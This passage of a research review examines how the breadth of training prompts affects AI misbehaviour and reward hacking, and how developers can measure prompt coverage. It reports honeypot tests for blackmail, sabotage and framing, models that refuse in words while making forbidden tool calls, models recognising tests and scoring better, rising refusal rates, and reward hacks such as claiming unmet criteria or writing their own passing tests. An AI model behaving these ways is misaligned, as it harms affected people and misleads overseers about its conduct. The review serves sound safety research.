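The last result is evidence against accidental rewards in the safety training as the cause of the original problem. It can't rule out a side effect of training in other skills, because the run concentrated on safety data. The experiment with stories shows that changing what a model expects of AIs can change its behaviour, but that might be true whatever caused the problem.

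### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets. They measured how often it misbehaved in three honeypots, which offered opportunities for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before this training, the average rate was 22%.

The first training prompts closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. A language model acting as a judge then removed any transcript in which the AI used the unethical option. Training on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%, even though they all showed the AI acting rightly in situations like those in the test.

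For the next version, the researchers changed how the model wrote its responses by adding instructions to the system prompt, the developer's text that comes before a conversation. They removed these instructions before training. The most effective ones told the model to act transparently, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans. The model rejected the unethical option in both versions, but the new responses were more likely to discuss the ethics of the choice instead of ignoring that option. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

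The explanations in the responses seem to have produced the gain, since the prompts and the final choice were much the same across the datasets. The amount of data doesn't account for it, because results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 transcripts.

### Advice conversations

The most efficient dataset didn't resemble the test. In it, a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more freely without human approval, because recent attacks moved faster than the staff could respond. The AI declines to recommend a threshold, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up human approval.

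The researchers built the dataset from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that describes how the model should think and behave. Claude drafted each prompt from a section of the constitution, then revised the prompt to improve it and make it more realistic. Guided by extra instructions in the system prompt, it next wrote a response, which it then rewrote to follow the section more closely.

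| Prompts | Treatment of the responses | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | None | 22% |
| Close to the test | Judge removes bad actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Close to the test | Extra instructions, then the judge | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Close to the test | Extra instructions, then the judge | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice | Extra instructions and rewriting | 3 million | About 1% |
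| Advice, with unrevised prompts | Extra instructions and rewriting | Not stated | 2% |
| Advice | Extra instructions only | Not stated | 19% |

Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger that closely resembled the test. The advice set also gave the best overall result on a broader audit, in which another model invents situations and a grader looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the honeypot scenarios did not improve the audit result.

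Rewriting the responses mattered far more than revising the prompts. Without the final rewriting (last row), the same kind of prompts left the rate at 19%, only three points lower than before training. Revising the prompts accounted for only the difference between 1% and 2%, which was within the margin of error.

Extra instructions alone brought the rate down to about 3% with the close-to-test prompts, but not with the advice prompts. A model may need a clearer statement of the principles when the training situation is further from the test, but this is only a guess because the datasets also differed in size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of unfamiliar prompts, because only the advice responses had been rewritten to follow the constitution. A fairer comparison would use close-to-test responses rewritten in the same way.

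*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also provides evidence that responses matter. It compares models trained on records of agents carrying out the same tasks with the same harmless instructions. The trained models leaked information in 15.5% of tests when Gemini had produced the records and 11.0% when Claude had, compared with 4.6% without this training. The prompts can't explain the modest gap between the Gemini and Claude results, because they were the same for both.

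### Adding tools that the model doesn't need

The most direct test of prompt breadth used reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues started with chat environments that covered many topics. Most contained a harmful request or an attempt to bypass the model's safeguards, and had either a short system prompt or none. The researchers left the user's message unchanged, but added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help with the harmful request.

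The new environments were still quite unlike the honeypots, because the tools were never useful for the request and a human user was always present. Mixing the new environments with the original ones still made the model improve faster on the honeypots. The paper's introduction calls the reduction in misaligned behaviour substantial, while the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The second description seems safer, since the evidence is a difference in how quickly the scores rose.

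This result fits the diagnosis of a gap between chat and tool use, but it has two possible causes. The researchers added tools and changed the system prompts at the same time, and some of the new system prompts made the right decision harder. A prompt set with only the tools added would show whether the format mattered.

Training on the advice conversations nearly eliminated misbehaviour in tests that involve using tools, even though the conversations contained no agentic tasks. This suggests that format is not the main issue. Claude 4's training may have lacked practice in reasoning about conflicts between a goal and ethical limits, which chat can also provide.

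### The preference model as a filter

Kutasov and colleagues also tried filtering the close-to-test transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model it used for RLHF. This worked even less well than filtering with the judge, which had lowered the rate to 15%.

The judge was instructed to check only whether the AI had taken the bait, while the preference model scored the general quality of the response. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude, was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in these scenarios. They don't report a direct test of its scores, but the explanation is plausible. If it was trained mainly on comparisons of chat responses, the scenarios would have been unlike its training data, and reward models often score responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately. It might, for instance, have given too much credit for pursuing the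 assigned goal.

Adding such scenarios to reinforcement learning with rewards from the same preference model could therefore have reinforced the wrong behaviour. The researchers say the prompts worked about as well in reinforcement learning as in fine-tuning when the rewards were "appropriately aligned". In this case, widening the policy's prompts also required better rewards for them.

The filter is the only part of the study in which a learned proxy's errors clearly matter. The study doesn't show that the blackmail was proxy exploitation. Showing that would require evidence that blackmail, or some habit behind it, had earned a high reward in training. Kutasov and colleagues instead attribute the blackmail to training that seldom covered such situations. Broader coverage can fill that gap without making the supervisor harder to exploit. The researchers explicitly don't claim that their methods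 would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

### Documents as a substitute for prompts

Anthropic also trained models on documents without prompts or responses. Some were blog posts, academic papers or podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and others were stories about admirable AIs. Training on a large set of these documents that emphasized stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, models that started with such training kept their advantage over models without it throughout reinforcement learning.

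OpenAI got a much weaker result with a different set of documents. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of text in which AIs choose the right action in difficult situations. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to those situations. But after it learned to reason through maths and coding tasks, its average score on agentic tests was about the same as a model trained without the documents.

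The two companies used different kinds of documents, and OpenAI did no safety training afterwards, to isolate the effect of the documents. Their results also conflict less on blackmail. OpenAI's model did substantially better on a version of the blackmail test after reading about well-behaved AIs. Reading about badly behaved AIs also helped, but less. OpenAI suggests that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more salient to the model. Anthropic compared its stories with no stories, so its experiment can't separate this effect from the benefit of good examples.

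### The same conversations with a different reward

The clearest evidence on prompts and supervisors comes from another OpenAI study, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that tested traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The conversations covered 12 domains, including health, law and engineering, and each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

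The new model scored higher on 44 of 53 independent evaluations than a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. Across all 53, the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the new data did not specifically train it to behave well with them.

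The researchers then kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. This produced no significant improvement on ten representative evaluations, whereas the original reward had improved results on seven of them. Broad prompts therefore achieved little without the original reward.

Training on narrow prompts with the right reward did transfer to other areas. In another run, all the new conversations were about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. One of these evaluations gave the model impossible coding problems, which it could appear to solve only by cheating. Its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. This evaluation is more relevant to proxy exploitation than the blackmail tests are, but it measures a trained model's tendency to cheat, not whether the training prevents a policy from discovering an exploit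 that keeps earning reward.

Some of the improvement came from greater caution. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. When the researchers counted only cases in which neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. They didn't compare health-only and broader training on the same full set of tests, so it's unclear how much the other 11 domains added.

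### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Despite these successes, safety training in chat may not reliably carry over to tool use. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six leading models simulated tools and tried to induce them to take forbidden actions, such as retrieving patient records. Each model sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call. There were 219 such cases even with a system prompt that stressed safety. Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. A safety dataset with little variety in its system prompts would leave much of this variation uncovered.

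*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared matched requests with and without tools in five open-weight models. When tools were available, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on the model. The model with the lowest figure was not especially careful, since it used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt cut the failure rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

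The versions with tools named the tools explicitly, so the wording of the request changed along with the format, and the gap is the combined effect of both changes. Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. They measured the activity associated with refusing in each model and found that it was weaker in four of the five when tools were present. Restoring it prevented only some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all.

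In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers trained models to refuse harmful requests in text, with no tool calls in the training data. Three combinations of model and training method also showed better control of tool use without losing the harmless behaviour tested. The same method did not work cleanly on every model, and the researchers trained each model only once. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports a similar gap between chat and robot control in current leading models, although its tests were small and used one wording per task.

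Safety training can also remove a problem from ordinary chat while leaving it elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines models that earlier fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, a GPT-4.1 model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave a substantial number when the system prompt was about coding. A developer who tested only the kinds of prompt used in the safety training would have thought the problem was solved.

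Training on text refusals may transfer differently from training on ethical advice. A model can learn to write refusals without learning anything about when to call a tool, whereas an explanation of why an action is wrong applies to both text and tool calls. This remains a hypothesis because no experiment here compares the two kinds of training on the same model.

### Better scores on tests the model recognises

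Anthropic used the close-to-test scenarios to train only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Both did extremely well on the honeypots. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, records two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts.

That figure probably overstates the improvement. Sonnet 4.5 was much more likely than earlier models to mention that it might be in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low rates of deception (Fortune, 2025). When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. The model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, so recognising tests doesn't explain all of the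 improvement.

Anthropic no longer trusted the honeypot result with Haiku 4.5, because the model had so often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* therefore gives no full figures. It notes an almost perfect score but treats this as weak evidence about real situations, though a bad score would still have been informative.

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic replaced all the honeypot-like prompts with advice-style requests. The two models differ in other ways, so the change in prompts may not account for the whole difference.

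The change also did not stop the model from recognising tests. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned them less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end of training the rates were similar. Anthropic suspects that the advice-style training contributed, because it encouraged the model to think about the motives behind a prompt, which can include testing the model. However, recognising tests seems to have had less influence on Opus 4.5's behaviour. Suppressing the related internal activity slightly increased blackmail in some conditions and left the other two honeypot results unchanged.

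Anthropic no longer uses these honeypots as its main evidence about agentic misbehaviour. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports a small replication with four other recent models and also concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Anthropic reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, mentions being tested significantly more often than its predecessors, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

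## How to measure coverage

Developers can measure coverage in many ways, from counting prompts to comparing two models' probabilities for the same response. Some of these measures predict how accurate a model will be on unfamiliar tasks. But a limited search found no study testing whether any prompt diversity score predicts proxy exploitation. Developers still have to compare the proxy with a gold measure to detect exploitation.

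### Counts and tags

The simplest measure is the number of distinct training prompts, counted after removing exact duplicates. This count doesn't show how much the prompts differ. Egashira and colleagues used 32,000 distinct arithmetic problems, and their models still learned to exploit the checker.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, adjust the count for repeated wording. They split the prompts into pairs of adjacent tokens and calculate $u$, the share of pairs that remain after removing repeats. With $m$ prompts, the diversity score is

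$$d = u\sqrt{m}.$$

They fine-tuned models on 24 subsets of a preference dataset, each with between 1,500 and 36,000 prompts, and the final reward rose almost linearly with $d$. Much of this fit may reflect the number of prompts, since the square root already allows for diminishing returns. When they kept the number of prompts at 12,000 and chose half of them for variety, $d$ rose from 18.86 to 19.75. Reward rose in five of six comparisons, but by less than one point each time.

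Tags give more information about the kinds of prompt. A person or a language model tags each prompt with its topic or the skills it requires, and the developer compares each tag's share of prompts in training with its share in use. This would reveal the shortage of legal questions in the earlier example, but it can't reveal differences that the tags leave out. For example, topic tags might have made the coverage of Claude's safety training look good, when the gap was in the use of tools.

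### Embedding clusters and distances

An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. A developer can embed the training prompts and a sample of users' prompts, group them into clusters, and compare how much of each cluster comes from each set. This can reveal a neglected subject that nobody thought to label.

Another option is to measure the distance from each user prompt to the nearest training prompt. A large distance means the prompt is unlike anything in training. But this measure doesn't account for frequency, so a single legal question in the training set could make thousands of similar user questions look well covered.

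Embeddings can also miss small differences in wording that change which response is best. Two requests to explain armed robbery, one for lawyers and one for teenagers, would probably have similar embeddings, yet reward models often fail to adapt to such differences.

### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapt a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species. The inputs are $n$ items and a similarity function, which gives 1 for identical items and, in the simplest case, 0 for unrelated ones. The similarities form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. If $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, which always sum to one, the score is

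$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i\Big).$$

The result is an effective number of different items. It equals $n$ when all the items are unrelated and 1 when they are all identical.

Suppose 100 prompts are split evenly over four unrelated topics, and prompts within a topic count as identical. The matrix then has four non-zero eigenvalues of 0.25, one for each topic, and the score is 4. Now add 150 paraphrases to one topic. There are 250 prompts, but the topics' shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the score is

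$$\exp\big(-0.7\log 0.7 - 3\times 0.1\log 0.1\big)\approx 2.56.$$

The number of prompts has gone up by 150% and the score has gone down by 36%.

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the score to a family of scores that differ by order. Low orders give more weight to rare items, and the infinite order is the most sensitive to duplicates. The 250 prompts score 3.83 at order 0.1 and 1.43 at infinite order, so a developer should decide in advance whether rare topics or repetition matters more.

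The Vendi score measures variety and doesn't depend on what users ask. If 70% of users' prompts concern the enlarged topic and 10% concern each of the others, the 250 prompts match use exactly despite their lower score, and the original 100 under-represent that topic by a factor of 2.8. A set of prompts on four topics that no user raises would also score 4.

### Diversity scores and accuracy

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how well several diversity scores predict accuracy. They generated 1.5 million examples each for maths and for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They then trained over 300 models on subsets and compared subsets of the same size. All the examples for a task came from the same process, so their quality should have been similar.

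Their own score, G-Vendi, replaces the meaning of an example with its effect on training. A small language model calculates the gradient for each example, which is the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. G-Vendi is the Vendi score of these gradients. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and accuracy on unfamiliar tests:

| Diversity score | Maths | Language inference |
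|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Variety of skill tags | 0.81 | Not tested |
| Vendi score of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Average distance between embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Variety of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |

Jung and colleagues also built two sets of maths problems to show how embeddings can mislead. The first had many kinds of reasoning but few settings, while the second had few kinds of reasoning and thousands of fictional characters. Models trained on 10,000 examples from the first set reached 55% of a reference model's accuracy, compared with 38% for the second. The embedding score wrongly ranked the second set higher, but G-Vendi ranked the two correctly.

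G-Vendi uses the solution as well as the problem, so it measures the variety of prompts and responses together. The variety of responses can matter by itself. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compared fine-tuning on similar solutions with fine-tuning on diverse solutions from the same pool, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. On types of task left out of fine-tuning, diverse solutions raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 16.9 percentage points relative to similar ones.

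These results all concern solving problems, not exploiting a faulty reward. A diversity score can itself become a proxy to exploit. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a model whose reward depended on correct maths answers and on variety. It learned to give the correct answer and then add irrelevant text. Requiring the text to resemble the prompt didn't stop this, because the model added text that was only superficially related.

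### Estimated density ratios

A developer can estimate both factors of the coverage ratio described earlier, but in different ways. For the prompt factor, the developer can train a classifier to tell user prompts from training prompts, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives probability $p$ that a prompt came from a user, and its probabilities are accurate, the factor for that prompt is about $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 90% means the prompt is about nine times as common in use as in training.

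The classifier may rely on differences that don't matter, such as typing errors. Its estimates are least reliable for kinds of prompt missing from the training set, where the true ratio may be infinite.

The response factor is easier to calculate when one known model wrote all the supervisor's responses. The developer divides the trained policy's probability for a response by that model's probability for it. When people wrote the responses, the probability that they would give each one is unknown. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about the data used to train language models, but note that distillation is an exception because the teacher's probabilities are available.

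### The coverage profile

Chen and colleagues define the coverage profile, which records how often the response factor reaches each level, not just its maximum. For a target distribution $\pi$ and a model $\hat\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the prompt distribution. This is the share of the target's responses that the model gives at least $N$ times less often than the target does, so lower is better.

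Suppose the target solves a problem by a common method 90% of the time and a rare one 10% of the time, while the model uses the rare method once in 10,000 attempts. The ratio for the rare method is 1,000, so the profile is 10% for every $N$ above 1 and up to 1,000, and zero for larger $N$. If the model never used the rare method, the KL divergence would be infinite, but the profile would still be only 10%.

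Chen and colleagues prove that, when the reward is correct, a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. They also trained models on a graph reasoning task and compared the profile with KL divergence, which ranks models in the same order as cross-entropy, the usual training loss. KL divergence kept improving during training, while the profile sometimes got worse. Both predicted success about equally well when the model had only a few attempts at each problem, but the profile predicted it better when the model had many.

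One reason is that KL divergence adds up small differences at every token, so it grows with the length of the response. In the experiments, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to length, but the profile didn't.

The same calculation can measure a supervisor's response coverage, with the trained policy as the target and the reference policy that wrote the supervisor's data as $\hat\pi$. In the earlier example, the trained policy answers half of all legal questions with a disclaimer that was 500 times rarer in the reference policy's answers. The profile at $N=100$ is therefore at least 50% for legal questions, which tells the developer that the reward model is scoring many responses of a kind that was rare in its training data.

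The profile doesn't show whether the scores are wrong, and Chen and colleagues' result for best-of-N assumes a correct reward.

### The gap between proxy and gold scores

Developers can compare the proxy and gold scores separately for each cluster of prompts. The two may use different scales, so a standardised gap for a cluster $c$ is

$$G_c=\frac{\Delta r_c}{s_r}-\frac{\Delta g_c}{s_g}.$$

Here $\Delta r_c$ and $\Delta g_c$ are the changes in the average proxy and gold scores since training began, and $s_r$ and $s_g$ are the standard deviations of those scores for the original model's responses.

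The clearer sign of exploitation is a cluster where the proxy score rises while the gold score stalls or falls. A positive gap alone isn't enough, because random noise in the proxy also makes its score rise faster than the gold score. An overall average can hide such a cluster. If the gold score rises by 0.5 in nine of ten equal-sized clusters and falls by 1.0 in the other, the average still rises by 0.35.

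Averages within a cluster can also hide failures, so Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared whole distributions of scores in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preference labels in each round, with a larger reward model as the gold measure. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together over the rounds, but in every round the two distributions moved apart again once the policy was far enough from its starting point.

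### Gold measures that share the proxy's bias

The gap reveals only errors that the gold measure doesn't share. Suppose a policy learns to pad its answers, which lowers their true quality by 0.2 points, and both the proxy and the gold measure overrate padding by 0.5 points. Both scores rise by 0.3, so the gap is zero and training looks like a success. Shared errors also cancel out in the disagreement between two reward models. Adding test prompts or dividing them into finer clusters doesn't help, because the errors cancel out on every prompt.

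*OPD Before RL* (2026) trained two models to answer science questions and used a language model to judge the answers against a checklist. One of the trained models increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without providing the required content. A search for such claims flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% of the other model's. The judge initially gave the two models similar overall scores, 0.830 and 0.894. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with instructions not to give credit for claims alone, the scores fell to 0.404 and 0.889.

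The evidence for a link between prompt diversity and reward has a similar weakness. Song, Yu and colleagues ranked their training responses with one reward model and evaluated the results with a larger one from the same open-source project. If both models overrate the same features, part of the gain in reward could come from exploitation.

Developers can check a gold measure for biases by making edits that can't improve an answer, as Tamber and colleagues did with reward models. For example, developers could add a claim that the answer is complete. This method only finds biases that the developer thinks to test. Exact checks or careful expert review, where possible, are safer than another model trained on similar preferences.

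### Leaving out a whole domain

A leave-one-domain-out test measures performance on kinds of prompt that training left out, which a random test set can't do because it contains the same kinds of prompt as the training set. The developer trains on all domains but one, tests on the missing domain, and repeats this for each domain. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies the method to individual datasets and reports a result for each as well as a pooled result.

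The effect of leaving a domain out of training varies greatly. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested a model that judges whether an AI agent has followed a set of rules. The model's accuracy was about 93% on the domains it had trained on and averaged 90.8% on the domains left out.

*REVELIO* (2025), a study from outside language modelling, estimated people's mental workload from eye tracking and other bodily signals. It measured performance by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leaving out the target domain lowered AUROC by 0.05 to 0.09 for three of the four domains, but by almost 0.5 for driving. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed the almost complete failure on driving.

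In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use a computer's command line on tasks from eight, four or two domains. Training on four domains worked about as well as training on eight, even on most of the tasks from the domains left out. With two domains, average performance dropped but was still well above its level before reinforcement learning. The two-domain set also had only about 800 of the 3,500 tasks, so having fewer tasks may explain part of the drop.

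These studies measure accuracy or success. To test for exploitation, a developer would need to record both proxy and gold scores on the missing domain. It also matters whether the domain is missing from the supervisor's prompts, the policy's prompts or both.

### Forecasting when exploitation begins

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, October 2026) describes a simulator that forecasts when exploitation will become common in a planned training run. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the model's responses are hacks.

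The researchers used coding problems with two deliberate loopholes. In one, the model could earn full reward by writing its own test and passing it. In the other, it could pass by memorising the example answers in the prompt. They recorded 325 training runs of two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

For each prompt, SimHack tracks the probability that the model's response is correct, a hack or something else. At every step, it draws simulated responses and then updates the probabilities for all prompts. It learns the size of these updates from real runs, including how much a successful hack on one prompt makes hacking more likely on others.

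In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to forecast the median onset under eight training plans for the larger one. The plans differed in the order of the prompts, the number of responses per prompt and the learning rate. The forecasts were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the real onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each plan were less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67.

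One of the eight plans had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and so got the same default value. Without that plan, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

The model's initial rate of hacking did not determine the onset, and some models that hacked more at first took longer to reach the threshold. Sampling more responses per prompt made the onset earlier, probably because the model was more likely to discover a rare hack. Starting with easy prompts also tended to make it earlier. The researchers used the simulator to choose four new prompt orders, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

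The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, while a single run of the larger model took about 49, so the method can save compute overall after a few forecasts. But SimHack needs a reliable detector of hacks, and it can only simulate prompts from the pool used in its reference runs, so it can't forecast the effect of adding a new domain. The tests also cover only two coding loopholes, not the errors of a learned reward model.

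### Diversity scores and exploitation

The search found no study that calculated a diversity score for several prompt sets and compared the scores with later exploitation. SimHack gives one reason to expect any such relationship to be imperfect. The order of the prompts made a large difference to when exploitation began, but the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, is the same for every ordering of a set.

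Wolf and colleagues come closest to a direct test of prompt coverage. They kept the number of preference labels constant and drew them from several rounds of data on the same 1,000 prompts. In one version prompts could repeat, and in the other each prompt appeared exactly once. Full coverage helped slightly at moderate distances from the starting policy. The test may have been weak, because if each of four rounds supplied a random quarter of the labels, about 68% of the prompts would have appeared even when repeats were allowed.

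Yao and colleagues found a larger effect from broad fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. After narrow fine-tuning, an agent that could earn partial reward learned to stop early. Its training reward rose while its scores on other benchmarks fell. After broad fine-tuning, those scores rose. However, the broad set was also larger, with 78,000 examples compared to 13,600 in the narrow one. In another experiment with sets of equal size, the broad set led to better performance after reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't measure exploitation.

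### A protocol for testing prompt breadth

A better experiment would vary the breadth of the prompts and keep everything else the same. With ten domains, for example, it could work as follows:

1. Set aside two domains for testing only, along with some prompts from each of the other eight.
2. Build a broad training set with 1,000 prompts from each of the eight domains, and four narrow sets with 4,000 prompts from each of two domains. Every set has 8,000 prompts, and each domain appears in one narrow set.
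3. Have the same model write two responses to each prompt, and have the same raters compare them. Check how often the raters agree in each domain, since a broad set could do worse simply because some of its labels are poor.
4. Train reward models on the broad and narrow sets, then train policies against each of them with both broad and narrow prompts. This separates the effect of the supervisor's prompts from that of the policy's prompts.
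5. Use the same number of updates and responses in every run, with the same KL penalty. Compare the policies at equal KL divergence as well, because a policy that has changed less may exploit the reward less for that reason alone.
6. Measure the proxy and gold scores throughout training on the same test prompts. Report the average, the worst cluster, each missing domain, and the point at which the gold score begins to fall.

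The number of responses per prompt should stay constant because it also affects the results. In one experiment by Song, Yu and colleagues, 12,000 prompts with four responses each gave a reward of 55.3, compared with 53.8 for 24,000 prompts with two each. The developer should also calculate the diversity scores before training, so that the experiment can test whether any of them predicts the results.

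Each condition needs several runs, since exploitation can begin at very different times under the same training plan. Wolf and colleagues used eight random seeds for most of their comparisons.

The worst cluster tends to look worse than it is, because it is selected from many noisy results. If 20 clusters have the same true gap and each measurement has a standard error of 0.1, the worst will appear about 0.19 worse than it is, on average. A developer can avoid this bias by using half of the test prompts to identify the worst cluster and the other half to measure its gap.
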